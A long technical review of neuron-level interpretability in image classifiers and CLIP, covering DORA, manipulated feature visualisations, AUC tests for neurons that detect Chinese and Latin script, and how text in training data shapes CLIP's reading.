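DORA uses generated images to calculate the distances, and a person then looks at a flagged neuron's generated images to guess what it detects. Later research has given reasons for caution about both uses.

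Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that somebody who controls a network can make these images show anything. They added a small circuit that distinguishes photos from generated images and passes on the original neuron's response to photos but an unrelated neuron's response to generated images. This let them replace the images for the entire output layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, while its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

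They then examined the unmodified network. If a generated image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photos of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for generated images were about as dissimilar to those for photos of the same class as the activations for photos of different classes are to each other. The similarity rose only in the last third. This somewhat supports the use of DORA, which usually works on the last layer before the output. But the test used only one network and images generated for its logits, and similar activations in late layers can come from different processing in earlier ones.

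Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that better optimisation cannot remove. Suppose a person knows the images that give a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and the two values. For any method of predicting the neuron's response to other images from this information, there is another function with the same two images and values for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range:

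$$\max_x |f'(x) - \hat f(x)| \ \geq\ \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the prediction. Always guessing the midpoint guarantees an error no larger than this, so seeing the images doesn't let a person guarantee a smaller one. The proof holds even if the person knows the function is a neural network. For example, two neurons that respond most to the same pattern of Chinese strokes could have identical generated images, even though one might ignore almost every photo while the other responds to any photo with a fence in it.

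This result describes the worst case, and generated images may usually be more reliable for neurons trained on photos. Still, it supports Geirhos and colleagues' advice to use generated images to explore a network but not to confirm what a neuron does, and to look at real photos as well.

The added circuit in their first experiment would be visible to anyone who inspected the network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar effect without changing the structure. Bykov, who led the work on DORA, is one of the authors. They fine-tuned a network so that, between the usual starting noise and a chosen target image $q^*$, the neuron's activation forms a smooth hill with the target at its top:

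$$f(q) = C - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert q^* - q \rVert^2$$

On such a hill, each optimisation step reduces the distance to the target by the same fraction, εγ. If this fraction is 10%, less than 1% of the distance is left after 50 steps. A second term in the training loss keeps the network's responses to real photos close to what they were.

In one experiment, the generated images for ResNet-50's "wolf spider" logit took on the features of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. The model's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the logit still recognised wolf spiders as well as before. In another, the generated images for an assault rifle feature in a CLIP-based weapon detector were made to show a penguin. The photos that activated each feature most were a better guide to what it detected. About 72 of the top 100 stayed the same for the spider and 91 for the rifle, and they still mostly showed the right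 object.

Deliberate tampering is unlikely in a standard ImageNet network from a well-known library. It matters more for an auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide, because DORA has no independent check on the images it generates. Comparing them with real photos would help, but DORA would then lose the advantage of working without data.

### Other ways to find or name neurons

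Several other methods start from concepts that a person can name. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) presents INVERT, which matches a neuron to a concept from a labelled dataset. It selects the concept for which the neuron's activation best separates images with the concept from images without it, as measured by AUC. It can also combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Network Dissection, an older method, needs pixel-level labels for each concept, whereas INVERT needs only labels for whole images. In tests on neurons with known concepts, INVERT was at least as accurate.

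INVERT gives a neuron a name and a score, which DORA does not. But it can name unit 768 "Chinese characters" only if somebody has labelled images for Chinese characters, and ImageNet's labels do not include them. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates methods that describe neurons in words, lists this need for labelled data as INVERT's main constraint, along with the need for more computation than a rival based on CLIP.

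*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a way to search many neurons at once. It uses a second model, trained on several kinds of data such as images and text, to represent each neuron as a vector that encodes its meaning. An analyst can then search the neurons for a concept or compare what two networks have learned. The analyst still has to think of a concept such as "watermark" before searching for it, but this is far quicker than labelling images for each concept. The results are limited by how well the second model represents the concept.

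*WASP* (2024) looks for spurious cues instead of neurons, using the weights of the final layer. When a classifier is trained on top of a model such as CLIP, the weights for a class start close to the vector for the class name and can drift towards the vectors of spurious features. WASP ranks concepts by how strongly they would activate each class and reports high-ranking ones that are unrelated to the class's meaning. This shows which cues the classes use, whereas DORA can flag a neuron that hardly affects any class.

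*Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment* describes a method conceptually closer to the Extreme-Activation distance. It alters an image to change one classifier's output, feeds the altered image to other classifiers and checks whether their outputs change too. If an image altered to raise the score for "broom" also raised the score for "safe", the two classes would probably share a cue. The paper tests the method on classifiers for facial features and water birds, not on watermarks.

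A cue may also be spread over many neurons. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a large search for harmful spurious features in ImageNet, uses principal component analysis to find combinations of neurons whose activity varies together within a class. An earlier study of single neurons had reported no spurious features for koalas, indigo buntings and mountain bikes, but these combinations revealed leaves, twigs and forest respectively. DORA compares neurons one at a time, so it could miss such a cue if no single neuron responds to it unusually.

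## How is a neuron's response to Latin or Chinese script measured?

The photos that most activate a neuron suggest what it detects, but they do not show whether it responds to writing or to the objects that usually appear with it. *B-cos Networks* found that the 500 photos that most activated its watermark neuron came from only a fraction of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If many of those photos showed brooms with a seller's name, the neuron could be responding to the broom, the name or both. Bykov and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each neuron's response to the same photos with and without added characters.

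### Adding random characters to photos

Bykov and colleagues began with a public sample of 1,000 ImageNet photos and left out two that already had watermarks, from the classes "carton" and "terrapin". They used the remaining 998 photos, each 224 by 224 pixels, as the images without added text. They then copied each photo and added a string of seven characters to the copy, at a random position and in font size 30. For the Chinese test, they drew the characters at random from the 20 most common Chinese characters. For the Latin test, they used the English alphabet in a similar way.

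Seven different characters from a set of 20 can form more than 390 million strings, so a neuron cannot get a high score by responding to only one phrase. The test would therefore miss a neuron that responds only to certain words, such as the "spider" neuron in CLIP.

### Calculating AUC

For each neuron, Bykov and colleagues computed the activation on all 1,996 images and summarised the result as an AUC. Let *X* be the images without added text and *Y* those with it. The AUC is the share of pairs, one image from each group, in which the image with text has the higher activation:

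$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|X|\,|Y|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{y \in Y} \mathbb{1}[f(x) < f(y)]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a neuron has these activations on four photos:

| Photo | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Bicycle | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Teapot | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Fence | 1.4 | 2.0 |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The dog with text (0.7) has a higher activation than two of the photos without text, the bicycle with text (1.1) has a higher activation than three, and the teapot and the fence with text each have a higher activation than all four. The photo with text therefore has the higher activation in 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 pairs, so the AUC is 13/16, or about 0.81. The full test has 998 × 998 pairs, almost a million.

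In this example, adding text raised the activation for every photo. The AUC is still well below 1 because it also compares different photos, and the fence without text has a higher activation than the dog or the bicycle with text. AUC therefore depends on both how much the text raises the activation and how much the activation varies between ordinary photos. Comparing each photo with and without text would isolate the effect of the text. The test images would allow this, but AUC does not use the pairing.

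*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* points out that AUC is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney statistic, which researchers use to test whether two groups differ by more than chance. With 998 images in each group, an AUC of about 0.53 is significantly different from 0.5 at the 5% level. A neuron that barely separates the two groups can therefore pass the test, so the size of the AUC matters more than its statistical significance.

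Some neurons have a lower activation when text is present. If the two columns in the table were swapped, the AUC would be 3/16, or about 0.19. This neuron distinguishes the two groups just as well as the original one, but a search for high AUCs would miss it. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, differentiability:

$$d = \max(\text{AUC},\ 1 - \text{AUC})$$

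The measure *d* is 0.81 for both neurons. It was also used to rank the neurons in a feature layer, and the most sensitive ones were left out when a new output layer was trained on Caltech-256, a collection of object photos. However, *d* alone does not show whether text raises or lowers the activation.

### Script detectors in three networks

The DORA study used the test to check neurons that its outlier search had flagged and others close to them on the map:

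| Network | Neurons in the layer | Chinese characters | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 154 (AUC 0.94); neighbours 129, 347, 489, 81, 439, 282 | none reported |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 397, 484, 806, 1131 | none reported |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 768 | 427 (AUC 0.84); neighbours 733, 507, 463 |

Unit 154 had the highest AUC for Chinese characters in its layer, and sensitivity generally decreased with distance from it on the map. Unit 427's AUC of 0.84 means that in about one in six pairs, the photo without added text activated the neuron at least as strongly as the photo with added text.

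Bykov and colleagues also checked ResNet18 in two ways that did not involve adding characters to images. They searched a million ImageNet training photos for those that most strongly activate unit 154 and its six neighbours, and found photos with Chinese watermarks among the top 15. They also fed the images generated for these neurons back into the network, and the classes it predicted most often included "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" and "broom". The images generated for these classes' logits had similar patterns resembling Chinese characters.

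INVERT, the method that labels neurons with concepts from a dataset, provides separate evidence about unit 154. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* first applied it using ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos and their usual labels, and the best description of the unit was "African chameleon". The paper then added 50 images with random Chinese text and 50 with random Latin text, each group with its own label. The best description changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

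In the same paper, units 154 and 296 had two of the three largest weights from ResNet18's feature layer to the "carton" logit. Unit 296 detects boxes. On a photo of a carton with a watermark, a heatmap for unit 296 highlighted the box, and one for unit 154 highlighted only the watermark. So there is evidence that unit 154 responds strongly to Chinese characters and that this response can raise the "carton" score through its weight.

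### A survey of 20 networks

*Mark My Words* extended the test to 20 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet to two vision transformers, and to Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and numerals. It used the 20 most common characters of each script and all ten digits. Bykov and colleagues calculated an AUC for each of the 1,000 class logits in every network, then averaged each logit's AUC over the networks.

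Chinese characters produced clearly higher scores than Latin letters, Hindi characters or numerals, with classes such as "carton" and "broom" near the top. The top classes for the other three were connected with text. The logits that fall when Chinese characters appear had an average AUC well below 0.5. Bykov and colleagues describe these logits as detecting the absence of a watermark.

Part of the gap between Chinese and Latin may come from the width of the added text. In most image software, the font size is roughly the height of a character in pixels. Chinese characters are about as wide as they are high, so seven of them at size 30 take up about 210 of the photo's 224 pixels of width. Latin letters are roughly half as wide on average, so seven take up perhaps 110 pixels. Each cell in a 7 by 7 activation map corresponds to about 32 pixels of width, so the Chinese string crosses around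 seven cells and the Latin one around four. A neuron that responded equally strongly to both scripts wherever they appeared would therefore have a higher average activation for the Chinese string.

The size of the text cannot easily explain which classes respond, though. A longer string of Latin letters should make a photo look more like a web site, but there is no obvious reason it should make it look more like a broom. The set of classes that respond is therefore better evidence for learned watermarks than the gap in AUC.

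The scores of 0.94 and 0.84 also don't show that unit 154 is a better detector than unit 427, because of the size difference and because the units belong to different networks. And Bykov and colleagues removed only the two photos with watermarks, so some of the photos "without text" presumably still show book jackets or web sites. These photos should activate a Latin detector even before anyone adds letters, and so lower its AUC.

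Nearly all of the networks had sensitive logits. GoogLeNet had the most, with 285 of its 1,000 classes. The survey counted classes with a high *d*, so the 285 may include classes whose logits fall when Chinese characters appear. The count also depends on the threshold for a high *d*.

More importantly, almost none of the 998 photos show a broom, so the AUC for "broom" mainly measures how the characters affect its logit on photos of other things. Chinese characters might raise that logit from −3 to −1 on a photo of a dog while the correct logit stays at 12. If this happened on most photos, the AUC for "broom" would be high, but the predictions would not change. The survey therefore shows that information about Chinese characters reaches many class scores, but not how many classes the network would wrongly predict.

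The survey also found multiple neurons with a *d* above 0.95 in the feature layers of several networks, including ResNet18, DenseNet161 and GoogLeNet. That seems to conflict with the DORA study, in which the highest AUC in ResNet18's feature layer was 0.94. Some of these neurons may activate less when Chinese characters are present, which would give them a high *d* but a low AUC. Alternatively, the new random strings may have produced somewhat higher scores. Small differences between AUCs from separate tests are weak evidence.

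### Ranking and influence

AUC depends only on the order of a neuron's activations, so multiplying them all by 100 would not change it. AUC therefore does not measure how much the neuron contributes to a class score.

A neuron with a lower AUC can have more influence on the classifier's output. Suppose the activation of neuron A is always between 0.500 and 0.505 on photos without text, and text raises it by 0.01. Every photo with text then has a higher activation than every photo without it, so the AUC is 1. The activation of neuron B varies evenly between 0 and 10 on photos without text, and text raises it by 2, so its AUC is only 0.68. If both neurons have a weight of 0.5 for "broom", text raises the "broom" logit by 0.005 through neuron A and by 1 through neuron B, which is 200 times as much.

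The change in activation within each photo, averaged over photos, would be a useful addition to AUC. For a neuron in the feature layer, multiplying this average by the neuron's weight for a class gives its exact average contribution to the change in that class's logit. In the example with four photos, text raises the activation by 0.6 on average, so a weight of 0.5 would add 0.3 to the logit. This would multiply the odds of that class against a class with an unchanged logit by about 1.35.

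A more direct test is to switch neurons off. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) did this for a photo of a safe with a watermark across the middle. It extended layer-wise relevance propagation to show how much each channel contributes, and used this to find the 20 channels in a late layer of a VGG-16 network that contributed most at the watermark. It then set their outputs to zero one after another. These channels had supported the "safe" prediction, but the network still recognised the safe without them. This is only one photo, but it shows that a network can have several channels that respond to a watermark and still rely mainly on other features.

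### Chinese script or dense strokes?

The photos that activate a channel most strongly can also fail to reveal that it responds to writing. For number 361, one of those channels, they show thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, with no visible watermarks. But in the same study, most of the photos in which the channel contributed most to the correct class's score showed written characters. They came from classes including "whistle", "mop", "screw", "can opener" and "safe". The channel also contributed to correct predictions of pumas, because of their whiskers, and of spider webs.

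Channel 361 therefore detects thin white strokes, and the network often uses it to recognize writing. It would probably do well in a test that adds white text to images. Neurons such as 154 and 768 may be similar, or they may respond specifically to Chinese characters.

The test with 998 photos cannot show whether a single neuron responds specifically to one script, because the comparison images have no added marks. A neuron could have a high AUC because it responds to Chinese characters, to any writing, or to any dense pattern of lines. Bykov and colleagues report the response of unit 768 to Chinese characters and of unit 427 to Latin letters, but not the response of either unit to the other script.

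The INVERT result for unit 154 seems stronger, because the dataset included Latin text and the method still selected the label "Chinese text". However, the AUC of 0.99 is weak evidence that the neuron is specific to Chinese. A neuron with an activation of 1 for all 100 images with text and 0 for the 50,000 photos would still have an AUC of about 0.999 for "Chinese text", because the 50 images with Latin text would be only 0.1% of the comparison group. Unit 154 does appear to prefer Chinese, since "Latin text" must have had a lower AUC, but the paper does not give that figure and the difference could be small.

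Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this is a general weakness. They took the correct concept for each neuron, randomly removed half of its labels and checked whether the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, as it should with a good measure. The form of AUC used by INVERT passed this test for only 53% of neurons on average across their vision and language experiments, compared with 99% for Pearson correlation. When a concept is rare, the images that lose their label join a much larger comparison group and hardly affect the AUC. For the imaginary neuron above, the Pearson correlation would be 1 with the label "any text" but only about 0.71 with "Chinese text".

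The survey's four kinds of characters provide a partial control. Hindi letters hang from a horizontal line and have many curves and strokes, so a network that responded to any dense strokes should also respond to Hindi. Yet Hindi scored clearly lower than Chinese, and the classes that responded most to it were associated with text. This is evidence that stroke detection alone doesn't explain the responses of classes like "broom". The evidence is limited, however, because it concerns class logits, which combine hundreds of neurons, and because the Hindi strings probably took up less space than the Chinese ones.

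A better control would be to cut the added Chinese characters into pieces and rearrange them within the same area. The pieces would have the same colour, total size and amount of ink, and mostly the same strokes, but would form no recognisable characters. If unit 768 responded much more strongly to the intact characters, it would be detecting something about how Chinese characters are put together. If it responded equally to both, it would be a stroke detector, and fences or spider webs might activate it too.

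To test whether a neuron distinguishes Chinese from other writing, researchers could put Chinese characters on one copy of each photo and Latin letters of the same total width on another, then calculate the AUC between the neuron's activations on the two sets of copies. Japanese and Korean text would be harder to distinguish from Chinese, because Japanese uses many Chinese characters and Korean letters form similar square blocks.

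The font and size also need to vary. All characters in the existing test are the same size, whereas real watermarks range from large names across the middle of a photo to small web addresses in a corner. The watermarks that channel 361 responds to have thin white letters and are sometimes hard to see. A neuron that learned from such watermarks could respond differently to them than to the clearly visible strings in the test, so its AUC may not predict how it responds to a real product photo.

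## What do CLIP's neurons make of Latin and Chinese writing?

Many of CLIP's neurons respond both to particular English words and to the things those words name, while Chinese characters mainly activate neurons associated with a region of the world. Goh and colleagues reported this difference in 2021, in the study that described the Spider-Man neuron. Later research on CLIP's training data helps to explain it.

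### How Goh and colleagues examined the neurons

Researchers studied the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four versions of CLIP, mainly RN50x4, a mid-sized version with 2,560 neurons in that layer. As in studies of ImageNet classifiers, they looked at generated images and at the photos that activated each neuron most. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which words activated each neuron most. Real words are needed to show that a neuron responds to a meaning, because random characters can only show that it responds to a script.

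Generating images is difficult for a neuron that responds to both faces and words, because the result may mix the two or show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the process towards a theme, such as text. They trained a linear classifier on an earlier layer to separate images of the theme from ordinary images, and then looked for the image *x* that maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

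Here *g(x)* is the earlier layer's activations, *f* computes the neuron's activation from them, *w* is the classifier's weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The added term favours earlier-layer activations that are typical of the theme and raise the neuron's activation. The method can then produce different pictures for the same neuron, such as a word for the theme "text" and a portrait for the theme "face".

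In a random sample of 50 neurons, 76% were judged to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each understandable on its own, and 6% remained unexplained.

### Words, meanings and spelling

Many of these neurons respond to both a thing and its name. One responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Another responds to smiles and to words such as "joy". OpenAI describes a finance neuron, number 1330, that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". For comparison, Goh and colleagues examined a face neuron in Inception-V1, the ImageNet classifier, and found that it did not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

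A few neurons respond to spelling instead of meaning. Goh and colleagues call them typographic neurons, and their main example detects the ending "-ing". Its activation depends roughly on how many single-letter changes separate a string from the pattern, and it still responds when the text is rotated or resized. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help CLIP represent text it cannot fully read. Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP can match nonsense strings, which would fit this explanation but does not show that these neurons are responsible.

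Spelling and meaning also mix within single neurons, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The same mixture appears across the whole layer. Goh and colleagues gave each word a vector by feeding an image of the written word to the image encoder and subtracting the average over 10,000 English words. The nearest neighbours of "France" include "French" and "Paris", which are related in meaning, but also "Francis" and "Pairs", which only look similar.

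Without the subtraction, the vectors of two different words in one example had a cosine similarity of about 0.98, because both pictures show black text on a white background. So a picture of a word produces a large response that depends little on which word it shows. Some of this response may come from the white background, and the comparison cannot show how much comes from the writing. CLIP also has neurons that respond to watermarks, and these neurons seem closer to the script detectors in ImageNet classifiers.

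### Region neurons

Chinese writing activates what Goh and colleagues call region neurons. These respond to many things associated with a region, including the names of its countries and cities, its architecture, clothing and wildlife, well-known people, and the faces of its most common ethnic group. They also respond to the local script, unless it is the Latin alphabet. Many respond to the right part of a world map, even an unlabeled one.

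To estimate how common region neurons are, Goh and colleagues looked at the five English words that most activated each neuron. For 64 of RN50x4's neurons (2.5%), all five words were geographical. This count leaves out neurons whose top words are merely associated with a place, such as "hockey" for Canada. Including these, they estimate that about 4% of neurons are regional, or as many as 8% with a looser definition. In RN50x4, that is roughly 100 to 200 neurons.

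A region neuron that responds to Chinese characters regardless of their meaning is a script detector by the definition used for unit 768. But a high activation is weaker evidence of writing, because a flag or a temple could also cause it. The images that activate a neuron most strongly can also be misleading. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images at different activation levels for a neuron that responds most to the word "Ghana". Flags, country names and other national symbols dominated the highest levels, but medium activations were much more common and came mostly from images of people of African descent. Similarly, a neuron for China could have signs in Chinese among its top images but respond mostly to other things in everyday photos.

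No region neuron stands for the Latin alphabet, which makes sense because Latin letters appear in photos from most of the world. They are a much weaker clue to where a photo comes from than Chinese characters are.

### Which languages does CLIP connect to meaning?

CLIP's training data was filtered for English, but some neurons respond to other languages. A "positivity" neuron responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and also to "Congratulations", "Felicidades" and the Indonesian "Selamat". Indonesian is not related to English, so the neuron does not depend on similar-looking words in related languages, but Indonesian does use the Latin alphabet. Goh and colleagues found no word in a non-Latin script that CLIP connected to its meaning. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese writing activated the corresponding region neurons and apparently nothing more specific.

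This unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than a measured score. A search of single neurons can also miss information that is spread over many of them. For example, CLIP often recognises photos of San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron. CLIP might similarly hold some information about common Chinese words that no single neuron reveals. A better test would be to print class names in Chinese and check whether the whole image encoder matches them to the right photos, as Materzyńska and colleagues did with English.

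Goh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference, and both could be true. More text in Latin-alphabet languages may have got past the English filter, or a language may be easier to learn from a few examples if the network has already learned its alphabet.

### Why captions reward reading

The way CLIP learns explains why it reads at all. For image *i* in a batch, the part of the loss that compares it with all the captions is

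$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between image *i* and caption *j*. Suppose a batch contains ten photos of brooms from different brands, with the brand printed on each handle and repeated in the caption. If the encoder recognises only the broom, all ten captions fit equally well. The correct one gets a probability of 0.1, and the loss is 2.3. If reading the brand raises the correct similarity by 3, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. An ImageNet classifier gains nothing from telling the brands apart, because all ten photos have the label "broom".

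An English caption rarely repeats the Chinese characters in a photo, but it may well contain "Beijing" or "Chinese restaurant". Recognising the script helps CLIP match the photo to such a caption, but distinguishing individual characters usually doesn't. This would explain why Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to Chinese writing in general and associate it with a region.

How often do captions repeat the text in an image? Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured this for LAION-2B, the larger version of LAION. They ran text-recognition software on almost two billion images and compared the words it found with the captions. In 61% of the images with text, at least one word also appeared in the caption. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 90%, which does not fit its own counts.) They also examined MMC4, which places images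 within longer web texts, and CC12M, a smaller set of captioned web images:

| Collection | Images with text | Caption words also in the image | Including near matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 54.6% | 15.4% | 30.5% |
| MMC4 | 50.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| CC12M | 37.1% | 6.2% | 16.8% |

Near matches allow for spelling mistakes by the software.

In *T-MARS*, a study of how to filter such data, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) checked 500 LAION pairs by hand. In 20.7%, the text was the only part of the image that matched the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19.1%, both the text and the rest of the image matched the caption, and in 9.8% the image contained unrelated text, such as a website's name. The sample is small, but the hand check did not rely on software, which can misread words.

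The overlap is probably higher in LAION than on the web as a whole, because LAION includes only pairs that OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28. CLIP could already recognise text in images, so this filter favoured captions that repeat it. When Lin and colleagues painted over all the text in LAION images, the average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. Painting over random areas instead lowered it only to 0.326. CC12M was not filtered with CLIP, and its overlap is about half that of LAION when near matches count. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can measure the overlap there.

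### Retraining with and without text

Lin and colleagues also trained new CLIP models on different parts of LAION-2B. With 12 million image-text pairs and a ResNet-50 image encoder, the model trained on a random selection reached 36.0% accuracy on ImageNet without further training, compared with 40.9% for the model trained on images without text and 12.9% for the model trained only on images with text. This last model was the best of the three at matching a word printed in an image to the same word given as text.

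To separate the effect of text in images from that of its repetition in captions, Lin and colleagues also trained models on three million images that all contained text. When no caption repeated a word from its image, accuracy was 19.3%, close to the 20.4% for a random selection. When every caption word also appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 1.2%. So text in images does little harm to object recognition unless the captions repeat it, in which case a model can match images to captions without learning what the objects look like.

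The best evidence that CLIP learns to read from text in its training images comes from a larger model, which Lin and colleagues trained on 107 million pairs after removing every image in which the software detected text. The average similarity between pictures of words and the words themselves was 0.163 for this model and 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI's model learned from almost four times as many pairs, which could explain part of the gap. But a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs from another collection scored 0.268, even though its ImageNet accuracy was only 17.6%, compared with 52.6% for the model trained on filtered images. The amount of data and general ability therefore cannot explain the difference.

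Maini and colleagues chose a less drastic filter. They covered the text in each image with the average colour around it, measured how well the covered image matched the caption, and discarded the lowest-scoring half. They then trained a new model on the remaining images with the text uncovered. The filter keeps a photo of a wine bottle labelled "vintage" but discards most images in which only the text matches the caption. Filtering a pool of 64 million image-caption pairs this way raised a ResNet-50 model's ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%. Many of the remaining photos still contain text that matches the caption, so training would still reward the model for reading some text.

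### Reading comes before meaning

CLIP learns to recognise printed words and to connect them to pictures at different points in training. Park, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, saved CLIP models at 32 points during training and tested them on 3,000 sentences, each paired with an ordinary picture of the scene and an image of the printed sentence. Object recognition improved steadily from the start. The models abruptly began to match printed sentences to the same sentences as text after about 200 million training examples, and their accuracy eventually passed 70%. They learned to match printed sentences to pictures of the scenes later, with accuracy reaching only about 10%, or 20% in a larger model.

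Captions seem especially important for this last ability. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) compared CLIP with two models of similar size trained on the same images without captions. All three could recognise printed words in different fonts and sizes. But a classifier trained on photos and tested on printed class names, or the reverse, scored well above chance only with CLIP. Only CLIP clearly matched photos to the right word over a similar-looking one, such as "horse" over "house" for a photo of a horse. Captions are not strictly necessary, because a seven-billion-parameter model trained on more images without captions also made some of these connections. Adding more images of text to a smaller model's training data helped only a little.

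These studies used English, but they suggest why CLIP did not learn what Chinese words mean. If reading English takes about 200 million examples and connecting it to pictures takes longer, CLIP may never get that far with a script that appears in a small share of its images. This supports the explanation based on the amount of data, but it does not rule out an advantage from knowing the alphabet, since CLIP has already learned the letters in "Merci" from English, unlike the characters in "谢谢" (Chinese for "thank you").

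Serbian would allow a direct test of the alphabet's effect, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Researchers could add the same Serbian texts to two otherwise identical training sets, using Latin letters in one and Cyrillic in the other. If the model trained on the Latin version needed fewer examples to connect Serbian words to pictures, the alphabet itself would matter.

### Models trained on other scripts

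Image encoders can learn what text in other scripts means if the training rewards it. *CLIPPO* (2022) presents a model that renders captions as images and processes them with the same encoder it uses for photos. Trained on captions in many languages, it matched images and text well across languages. However, its captions were cleanly printed, so they were easier to read than a shop sign or a watermark.

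Contrastive training can also teach a network to tell Chinese characters apart. *Chinese Text Recognition with A Pre-Trained CLIP-Like Model Through Image-IDS Aligning* (2023) describes a model that learns to match printed characters to descriptions of their parts. The description of 好 ("good"), for example, puts the component for "woman" on the left and "child" on the right. A text-recognition system that used these features outperformed earlier methods. Unlike training on English captions, this training rewards the model for distinguishing one character from another, but the descriptions concern a character's form, not its meaning.

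More recent evidence suggests that exposure to a script matters. *On the Design Fundamentals of Pixel Text Representation Learning* (2026) compared two models that process text as images. One trained only on carefully selected pairs of texts with related meanings, while the other first trained on a large set of multilingual Wikipedia articles. The extra training raised scores by about 3.3 to 3.5 points across diverse languages. In *M3DR* (2025), a study of document search, Hindi and Kannada documents formed separate groups early in training and overlapped almost completely by the end. The two languages use different scripts, so the model seems to have moved from grouping by script towards grouping by content. The comparison relies on a two-dimensional plot, though, which can hide remaining differences.

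A "Chinese" or "multilingual" version of CLIP does not necessarily recognize Chinese writing in photos. *AltCLIP* (2022) combines CLIP's image encoder with a text encoder already trained on many languages. It also describes an earlier method that trains a new text encoder on translated sentences, without images. That earlier method leaves the image encoder unchanged, so a region neuron responds to a Chinese sign exactly as before, even though users can type class names in Chinese.

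Yang, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Chinese CLIP*, trained five models on Chinese image-text pairs, first with the image encoder frozen and then with both encoders learning. In the second stage, reading the Chinese text in a photo could help a model match it to a caption that repeats that text, as with English in the original CLIP. The models matched images to Chinese captions very well, but this does not establish that they read Chinese in images, because a model can match a photo of a dog to a Chinese caption without reading anything in the photo. Testing the models' neurons with Chinese words, as Goh and colleagues did with English ones, would be more informative.

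Systems much newer than CLIP can also recognise a script without reading it well. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested text-recognition and multimodal models on many scripts. One model, olmOCR2, produced the right script for all 100 Telugu samples, but with 0% accuracy. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, chose the right script more than 99% of the time for both Chinese and Latin text, but its accuracy was 55% for Chinese and 83% for Latin. The gap was much smaller for Hunyuan, a Chinese model, which scored 83% for Chinese and 85% for Latin. Unlike CLIP, these systems produce text, so the results do not show what CLIP's neurons do.

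### Why DORA did not find text detectors in CLIP

Bykov and colleagues applied DORA to the last layer of the image encoder in CLIP ResNet50, which is smaller than RN50x4. They generated three images for each of the layer's 2,048 neurons. With a cut-off of 0.25%, DORA flagged six neurons, including neuron 1865, the one for white backgrounds. None of the six was a text detector.

They then examined groups of neurons on the map by hand and found a cluster of 14 related to Asia. Neurons for neighbouring regions, such as India, China and Japan, were close together. None of the 14 was among the six outliers. The cluster supports Goh and colleagues' account of region neurons, but Bykov and colleagues did not report how strongly it responds to Chinese characters.

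The cut-off partly explains the lack of text detectors. With the 1% cut-off used for ImageNet networks, DORA would have flagged about 20 neurons. But a looser cut-off would not solve the main problem, which is that DORA can miss behaviour shared by many neurons, and responding to written words is common in CLIP. If 4% of the neurons in this layer are regional, a neuron for China is one of about 80 similar neurons and is unlikely to stand out, however strongly it responds to Chinese characters.

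The test with random characters measures each neuron separately, so researchers could run it on all 2,048 neurons for both scripts. The 14 neurons in the Asian cluster might well have a high AUC for Chinese and a much lower one for Latin.

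## Where is text processed in CLIP's transformer versions?

In CLIP's transformer versions, a few attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, carry much of the information about writing to the final output. Most CLIP models in use are transformers, but the neurons described so far, including region neurons, belong to convolutional versions, so findings about them may not apply to transformers.

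### From patches to one vector

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches. ViT-B/16, one of the smaller models, cuts a photo of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and turns each into a token, a vector of 768 numbers. It also adds a summary token (usually written "cls") that belongs to no patch. After the last layer, CLIP uses only the summary token to calculate the vector that it compares with captions.

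Each of the 12 layers has two parts. The first consists of 12 attention heads, which move information between tokens. For the summary token, a head calculates

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

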